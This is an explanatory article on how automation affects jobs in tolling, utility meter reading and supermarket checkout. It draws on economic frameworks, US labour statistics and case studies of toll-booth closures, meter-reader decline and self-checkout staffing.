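# Automation and Jobs in Checkout, Logistics, Tolling and Utilities: Which Occupations Shrink and Which Roles Appear

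## How automation removes and creates jobs, and how the change is counted

Intelligent infrastructure is physical equipment that relies partly on sensors, networks and software to move goods, people, energy or payments. An electronic toll gantry reads a tag behind the windscreen and charges the driver's account. A smart meter sends a household's electricity use to the utility by radio. In a robotic warehouse, machines bring shelves to the person picking the order. In a supermarket, customers scan and pay for their goods at a self-checkout kiosk. Employers used to pay people to do all of this work, and they still pay people to do some of it.

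Economists define automation as the replacement of human work by machine work. Its effect on employment is hard to measure because machines rarely take over a whole job at once, and because official statistics capture some kinds of job loss far better than others.

### Tasks and occupations

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as scanning an item or taking a payment. An occupation is a category of job in official statistics, such as cashiers or hand packers, and it includes many tasks. Gong and Png studied supermarkets where customers paid at kiosks while cashiers still scanned the items, according to NUSEconDigest, an economics digest from the National University of Singapore. The same cashiers scanned over 10 percent faster at scan-only counters than at conventional ones. The kiosks took over one of the cashiers' tasks but did not eliminate the occupation. Whether a shop then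 needs fewer cashiers depends on how many customers it has.

Automation seldom eliminates an entire occupation. Many of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010, but automation was the main cause only for elevator operators (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020, *Automation*). The rest disappeared mainly for other reasons, such as people no longer wanting boarding houses or the telegraph becoming obsolete. However, an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving in this comparison.

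### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of the recent research starts from the framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). Making a product takes a set of tasks, and firms assign each one to people or to capital, meaning machines and software. Automation shifts tasks from people to capital, so the workers who did them lose that work. This is the displacement effect. But the product now costs less to make, so firms can sell more of it and need more people for the tasks that aren't automated. This is the productivity effect.

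Labour also benefits from new tasks that people do better than machines, such as maintaining the equipment. Economists use the term "new work" for job titles and specialties that did not exist in an earlier period. In the framework, automation always lowers labour's share of income and new tasks always raise it, but automation can raise or lower total demand for labour.

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, ties the size of the productivity effect to the saving on each automated task, which is roughly the percentage gap between the cost of using a worker and the cost of using a machine. In a hypothetical case, a worker does a task for $1.00, one machine can do it for 95 cents, and another can do it for 40 cents. The worker would lose the task to either machine, so the displacement is the same, but the first machine saves 5 percent and the second saves 60 percent.

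Acemoglu and Restrepo call the 95-cent machine a so-so technology: automation that replaces workers but raises productivity only slightly, so it creates little new demand for labour. Their usual example is the self-checkout kiosk. In MIT's *Study*, a news article about automation and income inequality, Acemoglu says such tools are good for a company's profits and bad for its service workers, with little gain in overall productivity. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports an MIT task force's argument that kiosks probably do raise productivity somewhat, or shops would have kept using cashiers. That is true, but a shop's decision to buy kiosks shows only that the shop itself saves money. Part of that saving comes from customers' unpaid scanning, which still takes their time.

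### How much demand can make up

Bessen and colleagues are less worried about automation than Acemoglu and Restrepo, and the main point of disagreement is how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Their main case is American cotton textiles. For more than a century, machines cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth while employment in the industry grew, because people owned few clothes and bought far more as prices fell. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the clothes they wanted. Productivity kept rising at about the same rate, but demand no longer kept up, so the workforce fell from 400,000 in 1940 to under 20,000.

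Bessen and colleagues also point to Dutch data in which firms that automate grow faster than firms that don't. Restrepo replies that this is to be expected, since a firm that cuts its costs takes business from its rivals, and that it therefore doesn't show what happens to total employment. One study in Bessen and colleagues' own table fits this explanation. It found that in Spain, employment rose at firms that adopted robots and fell at those that did not.

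Evidence on groups of workers at least partly avoids this problem. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and place of birth, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent in new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5 percent and its hours rose 26 percent. These figures compare groups, so they leave out any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay equally and cannot show whether the displaced groups ended up poorer in absolute terms.

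New tasks are therefore important, but better tools do not automatically create them. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technologies into five kinds: those that make labour more productive, those that make capital more productive, those that automate tasks, those that let less expert workers do expert work, and those that create new tasks. They argue that only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers.

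### A worked example

A simple formula puts these forces together for a single employer:

E′ = (1 − s)(1 + g)E + N

E is employment before automation and E′ is employment afterwards. s is the labour saved per unit of output (displacement), g is the growth in volume (including the productivity effect), and N is the number of new technical jobs (new tasks).

A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees installs machines that cut the labour needed per unit by 25 percent and hires 40 technicians to run them. If volume stays flat, employment falls to 0.75 × 1,000 + 40 = 790. To get back to 1,000, the firm needs 960 people in the old jobs, so volume has to grow by 960 ÷ 750 − 1, or 28 percent.

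| Growth in volume | Jobs at the old productivity | Jobs with the machines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 790 | 210 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 865 | 235 |
| 28% | 1,280 | 1,000 | 280 |
| 40% | 1,400 | 1,090 | 310 |

In the bottom row, the firm has 90 more employees than it started with but 310 fewer than it would need to handle the same volume the old way.

Automation could itself bring in the missing 28 percent in sales if it lowered prices and customers bought enough more in response. Suppose wages make up 40 percent of the firm's costs. Saving a quarter of the labour then cuts costs by 10 percent, before the firm pays for the machines and the technicians. If the firm passes all of that on to customers, each 1 percent cut in price has to raise sales by nearly 3 percent. If paying for the machines takes half the saving, as it might with a so-so technology, each 1 percent cut has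 to raise sales by more than 5 percent. Buyers of cloth in the early 1800s may have responded on something like that scale. Drivers on a toll road or households using electricity are unlikely to, so in most of these industries any full recovery in jobs has to come from growth that would have happened anyway.

The formula covers only one employer, so it leaves out jobs at the company that makes the machines, jobs lost at competitors, and jobs that appear elsewhere when customers spend what they save. It also counts positions rather than people, so the 40 technicians need not come from the 250 workers whose jobs disappeared.

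### Layoffs, attrition and avoided hiring

The invented firm can reach 790 in more than one way. It can lay off 250 people at once. It can also rely on attrition, which means not replacing people who quit or retire. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, it gets from 1,000 to 750 in under three years without dismissing anyone. If volume is growing, it may cut nobody and instead not add the jobs that growth would once have required, which is called avoided hiring.

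Layoffs are the most clearly recorded job losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 20,700 workplaces every month for its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, which separates quits from layoffs and discharges. According to BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), US employers made 5.3 million hires in January 2026, while 3.1 million workers quit and 1.6 million were laid off or discharged. BLS publishes these figures by industry and region but not by occupation, so a few thousand toll collectors can't be distinguished within the total.

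The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys displaced workers, whom it defines as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. For 2023 to 2025 it found 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years and another 4.1 million who had held it for less time. The survey categories do not separate positions abolished because of automation from those abolished for other reasons, such as a merger.

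When a shop cuts jobs through attrition, a cashier who leaves is counted as a quit whether or not the shop fills the post. The loss shows up only as a gradual fall in the number of people in the occupation. A shrinking occupation can still hire many people to replace those who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* defines openings as the change in employment plus separations, meaning the workers who retire, otherwise leave the labour force or move to another occupation. If an occupation shrinks by 10,000 jobs over a decade while 150,000 people leave it, it still has 140,000 openings.

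Avoided hiring does not show up directly in any of these statistics, since nobody left and the count may even have risen. Researchers can only find it by comparison, usually with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. In another invented example, if stores with new kiosks go from 100 cashiers to 90 while similar stores without them go from 100 to 97, the estimated effect of the kiosks is a loss of seven jobs. Restrepo's objection applies here as well, because the comparison is inaccurate if the kiosk stores drew customers away from the others.

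The cause of the growth matters just as much. In the table above, the firm at 28 percent growth has avoided 280 hires only if the extra volume would have come without the machines. If all of it came from lower prices that the machines made possible, the firm would have stayed at 1,000 jobs without them, so the machines eliminated no jobs. Companies that announce how many hires automation has spared them are making an assumption about why they grew, usually without stating it.

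### What the occupation counts cover

The standard American source for the size of an occupation is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a BLS survey of employers. According to the *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the survey samples about 1.1 million workplaces and sorts jobs into about 830 occupations. It leaves out workers in private households, most of farming and the self-employed, so it counts a driver on a company payroll but not one who works as an independent contractor.

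Two features of the survey make the effect of automation harder to see. The May 2025 figures pool responses going back to November 2022, so an abrupt change in the mix of jobs tends to show up late and smoothed out. The survey also counts full-time and part-time jobs alike, so if a store cuts its cashiers from 35 hours a week to 20, the number of jobs counted stays the same.

### What the ten-year projections assume

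Each year BLS also projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead. The projections cover more workers than the OEWS because BLS adds the self-employed, farm workers and household workers from other surveys. That is largely why they start from 170.3 million jobs in 2025, while the OEWS covers roughly 154 million. The two sources can give very different numbers for the same occupation, so a trend that starts with a figure from one and ends with a figure from the other is not valid.

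The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that total employment will grow 3.5 percent to 176.2 million in 2035. This total gives almost no information about automation because BLS assumes full employment in the target year, so the size of the labour force largely fixes the number of jobs. According to the technical note, if productivity grew faster by the same amount in every industry, projected output would rise but projected employment would not change. The projected division of jobs among industries and occupations is more informative.

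Within that division, technology can lower the number of workers an industry needs for a given output and change the industry's mix of occupations. The *Employment Projections* chapter of the BLS handbook lists five kinds of change that analysts consider for the mix: changes in what the industry produces, who employs the workers, how productive an occupation is, which occupation does a task, and whether a person or a machine does it. These distinctions help in interpreting job losses. If a utility hands its meter reading to a contractor, for example, the jobs move to the contractor and no machine replaces anyone.

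BLS projects past relationships forward and assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. When there is convincing evidence that a new technology will cause long-term structural change, its analysts adjust the figures, generally conservatively. BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has before. The historical data already include decades of electronic tolling, so the projections can carry forward the resulting decline in toll collection jobs. Driverless vehicles have hardly any history to project, so projections for drivers probably reflect past trends more than the effects of the new technology.

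The projections also can't be used to isolate the effect of a single machine, because, as BLS explains in its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, the figures combine the effects of every factor. For example, BLS projects that retail trade will lose about 27,500 jobs by 2035 and attributes the loss to online shopping, with no separate figure for kiosks.

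## Toll collectors and meter readers: one job ended by layoffs, the other shrank by attrition

Toll collectors took a payment from each car, and meter readers copied a number from the dial at each house. Electronics now do most of that work in the US, but the two groups lost it in different ways. Toll agencies stopped taking cash on a set date and often laid off hundreds of people at once. Utilities replaced their meters gradually over two decades, and the number of meter readers fell by more than half.

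### From the booth to the gantry

*Toll Collector*, an entry in an old federal dictionary of occupations, lists the job's duties as taking money, giving change, accepting prepaid tickets, and balancing the cash at the end of the shift. With electronic tolling, the agency identifies the vehicle and collects the toll later, so no money changes hands at the roadside.

The driver attaches a transponder, a small radio tag linked to an account, to the car. When the car passes under a gantry, an arch over the road, equipment on the gantry and in the roadway identifies the vehicle and its class, according to the Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission's *Open Road Tolling*. Sensors detect the tag and cameras photograph the number plate, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. If the system recognises the tag, software takes the toll from the account without an employee handling the transaction. If there is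 no tag, the agency uses the photograph to find the registered owner and posts them a bill, usually with a fee or a higher toll.

A toll agency can dismiss its collectors before it builds gantries. Pennsylvania's turnpike stopped taking cash in March 2020 and began billing drivers without tags by post as they passed through the old plazas. CBS News reported that gantry tolling began in the east of the state in January 2025 and was due to go statewide in January 2027. Contractors will need about two years to finish the change, which should save roughly $25 million a year, according to *America's Oldest Active Turnpike Will Pull Down All Its Toll Booths* (King, 2026). That saving can't include the collectors' wages, because the commission stopped paying them in 2020.

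### The work that moved to the back office

Charging a toll to a tag takes almost no labour, but charging it to a licence plate creates several tasks that toll booths never had. Staff must check photographs that the software can't read, match plates to owners, send bills, chase unpaid ones and answer drivers who dispute them. The Pennsylvania Turnpike charges a higher rate to drivers without E-ZPass, the tag used across the north-eastern US, to cover the cost of processing photos, mailing bills and tracking payments, according to the Pittsburgh Union Progress (2025).

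New York gives some idea of how much of this work there is. The state's Thruway has been cashless since 2020, and E-ZPass accounted for 95 percent of the tolls it collected in 2024. Even so, state auditors found about 92,000 transactions in three weeks, or about 4,400 a day, that the Thruway Authority could not bill because the plates were unreadable, according to *Griffo wants staffed toll lanes back* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1. The auditors also found thousands of wrong or missed charges at a single interchange near Schenectady. Drivers who can't settle a dispute through customer service can go to an Office of the Toll Payer Advocate.

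Accounts of these conversions give the number of collectors who left but not the number of clerks who replaced them, so the net loss of jobs is uncertain, though probably close to the gross loss. Florida officials put the saving from converting the southern end of their turnpike at $10 million a year, or about $37,000 for each of the 270 collectors and supervisors affected. A full-time collector in Pennsylvania earned $42,000 to $52,000 a year. If the Florida figure is net of the new billing costs, the back office cost only a modest fraction of what the booths had.

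The new tasks also belong to occupations that were not expected to grow. For 2022 to 2032, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected no growth in employment of billing and posting clerks and a 5.5 percent fall in employment of customer service representatives.

### Pennsylvania: a promise and a layoff

The Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission had been planning its conversion to cashless tolling since 2013 and testing it at several sites since 2016. On 16 March 2020, as the pandemic cut traffic, it stopped collecting cash. That day its chief executive, Mark Compton, wrote to employees that the whole system would still not convert until October 2021 and that affected staff could stay until at least January 2022. The letter appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania Turnpike toll collectors are blindsided by sudden layoff*.

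The commission and the Teamsters union agreed to a new contract in February, and it was formally in place on 19 May. On 2 June, the commission announced that it was laying off 492 toll collectors, according to The Bond Buyer, a public finance newspaper. The first of them were to leave on or after 18 June.

Compton attributed the layoffs to money and safety. AASHTO Journal's *Pennsylvania Turnpike Lays Off 500 as it Goes All-Electronic* reports that traffic had fallen by almost half since March, toll revenue was more than $100 million short for the fiscal year, and handling cash carried a risk of infection. Union officials called the virus an excuse. They had some grounds, since the New Jersey Turnpike, the New York Thruway and the bridges around Philadelphia had all gone back to taking cash by then. But Pennsylvania's turnpike had $14 billion in debt, and the commission had already frozen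 hiring, cut capital spending by a quarter and offered voluntary retirement, which 30 employees took.

The collectors' jobs were going to end anyway, but the pandemic brought the date forward by about a year and a half. Bobby DiPolo, a 55-year-old collector with 17 years on the turnpike, stood to receive severance of $700 for each year of service, or $11,900. At $20 to $25 an hour, that is 12 to 15 weeks of full-time pay, whereas working until January 2022 would have earned him about 80 weeks' pay. Jeff Glackin, who was 67 and had worked there for two years, stood to get $1,400.

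The package also included extended health cover and tuition reimbursement, in addition to any public retraining a collector qualified for. The state offered online seminars about government jobs, emails about openings at its driver's licence centres, and free training as a contact tracer. A Teamsters official said nobody knew how many tracing jobs there would be or what they would pay. In June 2020 the commission was still discussing whether its laid-off staff would get priority for state vacancies.

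### Massachusetts, Florida and the Golden Gate

Massachusetts cut a similar number of jobs, but far fewer people were left out of work. About two years before the booths closed in October 2016, its transportation department agreed with the toll workers' union to raise wages and let up to 200 collectors retire on better terms. A month before the closure, New England Public Radio reported that the state expected about 200 of the 400-odd collectors to retire, about 85 to get other jobs, and more than 100 to be out of work.

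In Massachusetts the last group bore the loss, but the state had hired all of them after it signed the deal. Toll booths still need staff until the night they close. The state also paid into an education fund, which the union distributed to members who wanted to train for work outside transport.

| Road | Collectors left | Posts ended | Retired or moved to other jobs | Lost their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
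| Florida Turnpike, southern end | 2011 | 270 | 80 | 190 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 2013 | 28 full-time | Some | The rest |
| Massachusetts Turnpike | 2016 | Over 400 | About 285 | Over 100 |
| Pennsylvania Turnpike | 2020 | About 500 | Few recorded | 492 |

About 70 percent of the affected workers in Florida were laid off, compared with roughly a quarter in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts figure is a forecast from the month before, and nobody in these accounts tracked the collectors afterwards, as economists have tracked the telephone operators replaced by dial exchanges. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the union agreement from that of age, since a workforce with many people near retirement is easier to shrink without layoffs. Still, the long notice must have helped, because a retirement offer is worth most to someone who has time to plan for it. Pennsylvania's collectors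 had 16 days between the announcement and the first departures.

Pay cuts were an alternative to layoffs for reducing the cost of the booths. In New Jersey, where E-ZPass reached the turnpike in 2000, officials had tried to hand toll collection to a private contractor. The collectors kept their jobs in 2011 by accepting pay cuts of $16,000 over two years. Bill Mullins, who had collected tolls for more than three decades, retired at 55 because of the cut. By about 2015 the turnpike had gone from some 900 collectors to nearly 200 full-timers and about 450 part-timers. The head count fell by only about 28 percent, but the hours of paid work probably fell by much more.

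### Will the booths come back?

New York lost the most toll jobs of any case covered here. The president of Teamsters Local 456 puts the number at about 1,100, most of them part-time. In December 2026, Republican state senator Joseph Griffo, with the union's backing, asked the Thruway Authority to reopen some staffed lanes because drivers keep complaining about wrong bills. The authority refused, saying that cars braking for a booth next to full-speed traffic would cause crashes.

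In September 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board also called for an end to manual payment lanes at highway toll plazas, according to *NTSB calls to eliminate toll booths where you can pay cash* (Cooper, 2026). The board cited an August 2024 crash on the Ohio Turnpike in which a tractor-trailer hit an SUV that had slowed to change lanes, killing two people. If toll agencies follow the board's advice, highways that still take cash will lose their remaining collectors for reasons of safety as well as cost.

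### A job that official statistics don't count

There is no official data series for toll collectors, so all these figures come from agencies, unions and reporters. O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's occupation database, lists "Toll Collector" as one of several job titles under Cashiers, an occupation with 3,157,200 workers in 2024. Pennsylvania's 492 collectors would be about one in 6,400 of those workers, and the roughly 2,300 posts at the five agencies that closed booths outright would be less than 0.1 percent.

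So BLS has no projection for toll collectors either. It publishes one for cashiers, and shops dominate it.

### Reading a meter from a distance

Meter readers do have their own statistical category, so their decline is much easier to follow. They mainly walked or drove a set route, read each dial and entered the figure in a book or hand-held computer. They also checked unusual readings, looked for broken seals and illegal connections, reported faults, and sometimes connected or disconnected a customer's supply.

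Automatic meter reading (AMR) took over the core task first. The utility fits a device that transmits the reading by radio or telephone line. According to Vault, a careers guide, a small crew can then collect readings from a passing van without going up to any house. The van still needs a driver, so AMR reduces the number of readers but does not eliminate the job. Smart meters send readings over a network at frequent intervals, so nobody has to drive the route. Many also let the utility switch the supply on or off remotely, which takes away part of the readers' secondary work.

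Inspection is harder to automate. A network can flag a meter whose readings suddenly drop, but someone has to visit to find out whether the cause is a fault, theft or an empty house.

### The forecast that missed

In *Meter Readers, Utilities*, a December 2007 chapter of its career handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 47,000 meter-reading jobs in 2006 and projected a 10 percent decline, to 42,000, by 2016. It already called meter reading one of the fastest-declining occupations, but expected automated meter reading (AMR) to take many years to reach every location.

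Meter reader jobs disappeared faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had forecast. The bureau's employer survey counted 45,770 readers in 2006, slightly fewer than the handbook's 47,000, because the handbook adds workers from other surveys. Adjusted to the employer survey's scale, the forecast for 2016 is about 40,900. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* already reported 40,630 readers, five years early, and by May 2022 the bureau counted only 20,460.

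| Employer survey | Meter readers | Average change per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52,510 | |
| May 2006 | 45,770 | −3.4% |
| May 2011 | 40,630 | −2.4% |
| May 2022 | 20,460 | −6.0% |
| May 2023 | 19,900 | −2.7% |

If the number of meter readers fell steadily from 2011 to 2022, there were about 30,000 in 2016. There were more if most of the fall came later. Data USA's *Meter readers, utilities*, which uses survey data about people rather than employers, gives 32,556 for 2014. The 2016 number was therefore probably between 30,000 and 35,000, a fall of a quarter to a third, compared with the tenth the bureau had forecast.

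Extending the recent trend would have produced a more accurate forecast. The bureau's own employer survey counted 52,510 meter readers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 45,770 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006*, a loss of 3.4 percent a year. At that rate, about 32,500 would have remained in 2016. The bureau, usually cautious about new technology, instead forecast a loss of only 1 percent a year, so it expected the decline to slow just as utilities were about to speed it up.

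The bureau has since made a similar forecast from a much lower starting point. It projects that employment in the occupation will fall from 21,100 in 2022 to 18,500 in 2032, or about 1.3 percent a year.

### Has the decline slowed?

The forecast of slow decline may be more accurate this time. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 19,900 meter readers, only 560 fewer than the year before, a difference within the survey's sampling error. *Meter Readers, Utilities*, an Arizona State University careers page, lists 20,430 jobs in 2025 and projects 19,055 in 2035, but gives no source for either number. Together, the figures suggest that employment has been roughly flat since 2022.

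The decline in meter readers since 2022 appears to be confined to the utilities sector. The sector had 6,470 readers in 2025, down from 7,320 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities* page, a loss of about 4 percent a year. It had close to 20,000 in 2006, so about two-thirds of those jobs have gone. If the Arizona State total is right, other employers had about 14,000 readers in 2025, slightly more than in 2022.

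Most of those other readers work for local governments, which employed 9,660 of the 20,460 meter readers in 2022. Many of them presumably read water meters for town-owned systems. Support-service firms employed another 2,110. Two features of these employers would slow automation.

Automated meter-reading equipment saves less where meter readers earn less. In 2022 a reader earned an average of $32.19 an hour at an electric utility, $21.98 in local government and $17.90 at a support-service firm. Some state figures fit this pattern. West Virginia had 0.52 meter readers per thousand jobs in 2022 and paid them $24.25 an hour, while California had 0.05 and paid $33.71. But New Jersey had a relatively high 0.31 and still paid $26.31, and poor states differ from rich ones in many ways besides wages.

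Scale probably matters as well. A smart-meter network has fixed costs, such as software and the staff who run it, and a town of 3,000 households has few bills to spread them over. The remaining readers work in places where the equipment has to get cheaper before it pays for itself, so their jobs are not permanently protected.

The way the job is defined may also keep the count of meter readers from falling further. O*NET OnLine's *Meter Readers, Utilities* includes titles such as Field Technician, Meter Technician and Utility Service Worker. Someone who once walked a route and now repairs the radio units on water meters may still appear in the statistics as a meter reader.

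### Where the readers went, and the jobs around the new meters

How utilities treated their meter readers is much less well documented than the toll closures, but the numbers are at least consistent with attrition. The projections for 2022 to 2032 imply about 1,400 openings a year in an occupation losing 260 jobs a year, so about 1,660 people, or 8 percent of the workforce, must leave it annually. If meter readers left at the same rate in the 2010s, employers as a whole could have made that period's 6 percent annual cuts without dismissing anyone.

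That is true only of the national total. The 8 percent also covers everyone who changes occupation, including people who were forced out. A utility that replaces all its meters in three years would lose fewer than a quarter of its meter readers through normal departures, and would have to find other work for the rest or lay them off.

There were other jobs in utilities. The 2007 handbook describes meter reading as an entry-level job that people took to move up to dispatcher or to an apprenticeship as an electrician or lineman, the worker who installs and repairs power lines. It also forecast many retirements across the industry. In 2025, utilities employed 65,310 power-line installers and repairers, ten for every meter reader. Their median wage was $49.55 an hour, compared with $30.38 for meter readers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities fastest job growth, private healthcare and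 social assistance most new jobs* (2026) projects 9.8 percent more jobs across the sector by 2035.

Meter readers who moved up to line crews gained from the change. It may have hurt school-leavers, who don't appear in layoff notices. They would once have started at the utility by reading meters, and now have to compete for apprenticeships from outside.

Smart meters have also created work, mostly installing and maintaining the equipment. Among recent job advertisements that Arizona State groups under this occupation, 511 were for meter readers, 289 for meter technicians and 186 for meter installers. Employers asked for skills such as hand tools, plumbing, excavation and leak detection, which are closer to a trade than to clerical work. Two contractors, Bermex and ACRT, placed 498 of the advertisements, while the Southern Company, a large electric utility, placed 41. Many of the new jobs may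 therefore lack the old job's route into better-paid utility work, and an installer's work on a project ends once all the meters are in.

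## Cashiers and self-checkout

Most cashiers work in shops, and only a tiny share are toll collectors. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, installed the first self-checkout machines in Atlanta in 1986 (Eom and Schneider, *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, 2024). *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) cites an industry estimate that 96 percent of US grocery stores have the machines and that 29 percent of grocery transactions go through them.

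Shops have split up the cashier's job and still employ 3.1 million people to do the remaining tasks, whereas toll agencies eliminated the toll collector's job entirely on a set date.

### Who does the work at a kiosk

Cashiers scan and bag goods, take payment, check the age of anyone buying alcohol or tobacco, and handle returns and questions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Cashiers*. Self-checkout divides these tasks among the customer, the machine and an attendant.

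| Task | Staffed lane | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Cashier | Customer; the attendant removes items scanned by mistake |
| Bagging | Cashier | Customer |
| Payment | Cashier | Customer and machine |
| Age checks | Cashier | Attendant |
| Theft control | Cashier | Scales, cameras and the attendant |
| Returns and questions | Cashier | Attendant or other staff |

A self-checkout machine largely takes over only one of the cashier's tasks, payment. The customer scans and bags for no pay, which is why Moradi and colleagues call the technology pseudo-automation. Much of the equipment exists to check the customer's work. A scale under the bagging area compares each item's weight with what the customer scanned, and a mismatch stops the sale until an employee clears it. A few shops have automated more. The clothing chain Uniqlo puts radio tags on its goods that its checkouts detect,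 so nobody has to scan them.

The number of cashiers a kiosk replaces depends on how slow customers are and how many machines one attendant can watch. If a customer takes twice as long as a cashier would, four machines serve as many people as two staffed lanes, so one attendant watching four machines does the work of two cashiers. An attendant watching six machines replaces three cashiers, and one watching three machines replaces one and a half.

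In Andrews's *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, managers at a north-eastern supermarket chain said they wanted one worker for every four machines, mainly to deter theft. Workers in California each watch four to ten machines, according to a state bill reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 442* (2025).

### A smaller decline than last year's forecast

The US had 3,106,300 cashiers in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 2,905,700 in 2035. That loss of 200,600 jobs is the largest in the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, ahead of general office clerks at 156,200. The projected decline for cashiers is 6.5 percent, about half the 13.2 percent projected for bank tellers.

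| Projection | Cashiers at the start | Cashiers at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–34 | 3,157,200 | 2,843,600 | −313,600 (−9.9%) |
| 2025–35 | 3,106,300 | 2,905,700 | −200,600 (−6.5%) |

The bureau lowered its projected loss of cashier jobs by 113,000 in one year. It attributes the decline in cashier jobs to self-service checkouts and online sales in its profile, but it doesn't explain the revision. The new forecast starts 50,900 jobs lower, so part of the loss in the old forecast has already happened. The other 62,100 is a change in outlook, because the bureau now expects that many more cashiers in 2035 than it previously expected in 2034.

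Faster growth in the whole economy explains little of that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its forecast for total employment growth from 3.1 percent to 3.5 percent, which accounts for about 12,000 cashier jobs. The rest must come from different assumptions about shops or how they staff their tills. Several big chains cut back on self-checkout in 2023 and 2024, which may have influenced the analysts, though this is a guess.

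Shops could cut all of these jobs without dismissing anyone. The bureau projects 521,300 openings for cashiers a year, all to replace people who leave. Adding the 20,060 jobs that disappear each year gives about 541,000 departures, or 18 percent of the workforce, so shops would only have to leave one vacancy in 27 unfilled. The people who lose out are mostly those who would have been hired next, and many of them are young. In 2006, workers aged 16 to 24 held roughly a third of grocery store jobs, according to Andrews.

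It is harder to separate the effect of kiosks on the decline from that of online shopping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects retail trade to lose 27,500 jobs to online shopping, only 0.2 percent of the sector's total. If cashier jobs fell at the same rate, about 6,000 would be lost. Nearly all of the projected loss must therefore come from cashiers making up a smaller share of employers' staff.

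That still doesn't isolate the effect of the kiosks. When a supermarket starts filling online orders, it may need more people to collect groceries and fewer at the tills, even without self-checkout. Shoppers who switch from a department store to an online retailer may also reduce the work for cashiers without changing total retail employment. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare shops with and without kiosks that face the same online competition and pay similar wages.

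### What happened to staffing when shops switched

Petrol stations adopted self-service decades before supermarkets did, and the best data come from them. The share of US stations offering self-service rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 80 percent in 1997. In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), Basker, Foster and Klimek used census records of individual stations for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992.

The records gave each station's total staff but not how many were attendants, so Basker and colleagues estimated how staff numbers varied with the gallons sold at full-service and self-service pumps, allowing for convenience stores and repair shops, which need their own staff. They assumed that a 10.5-gallon fill-up takes four minutes. For their preferred estimate, they followed the same stations over time and controlled for anything that affected all stations in a state in a given year, such as a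 rise in the state minimum wage.

Self-service gas stations needed about a quarter fewer attendants than full-service stations for the same sales. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three without it. Other versions of the calculation give a reduction of between about a sixth and a half, so a quarter is a rough figure. Self-service stations still needed someone to take the money, and most had no card readers at the pump.

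Gas stations in states with higher minimum wages had a larger share of self-service pumps. If a shop buys kiosks because wages rose, both the higher wages and the kiosks cause the resulting job losses, so it is misleading to treat them as rival explanations.

Drivers who pumped their own petrol in the 1980s saved money, because full service cost 6 to 10 percent more per gallon. Basker and colleagues estimate that converting a pump to self-service cost a station between $5,740 and $10,740 a year in revenue and saved only about $1,680 in wages. They think stations had been charging drivers who wanted service far more than the service cost. A supermarket customer, by contrast, usually pays the same price at a staffed till or a self-checkout. Any saving from self-checkout reaches that customer only if competition pushes down prices throughout the shop. The extra demand that might bring back some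 jobs is therefore likely to be weak, as it is for other so-so technologies.

There is less research on checkout kiosks themselves. *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, uses daily data from 20 shops of a South Korean office-supplies chain from January 2021 to May 2023. Three of the shops installed self-checkout, on different dates, and 17 did not. The study compares changes in the two groups using difference-in-differences. Because all the shops belong to the same chain in the same country, online shopping and wage rises should have affected both groups in much the same way.

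After the machines arrived, transactions at the staffed counters fell by about 16 percent relative to the other shops, and the average purchase there rose by 7 percent. The number of cashiers working on a given day fell by 4 percent. The shops in the study averaged 2.6 cashiers a day, so this means one fewer cashier on roughly one day in nine. Each remaining cashier handled about 10 percent fewer transactions. Small shops can't easily cut a fraction of a position, so a supermarket with 20 lanes might cut proportionally more.

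Even that small effect depends on how the shops are compared. It disappeared when Kim and colleagues matched each observation from the three shops with only the closest one from the others, but was around 3 percent with two, three or four matches. Their results show fewer cashiers, yet their conclusion describes staffing as stable. The data cover 13,005 shop-days but only three adopting shops, so one manager's scheduling decision could change the result. The study also counts people who served at a till, so a cashier who moved to stocking shelves would look like a lost job.

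Andrews is more doubtful that kiosks reduce employment at all. He interviewed 15 managers at seven supermarkets and the president of their union local, and examined employment statistics for the industry. Supermarket employment dipped in 2000–2004 and 2008–2010, around the time of recessions, and was otherwise fairly flat while self-checkout spread. Managers told him they were always hiring. One said he would hire twenty cashiers the next day if he could find them. The union contract then started people at $6.60 an hour, while nearby fast-food restaurants paid nine or ten dollars. Andrews also credits union contracts that limited how stores could use the machines.

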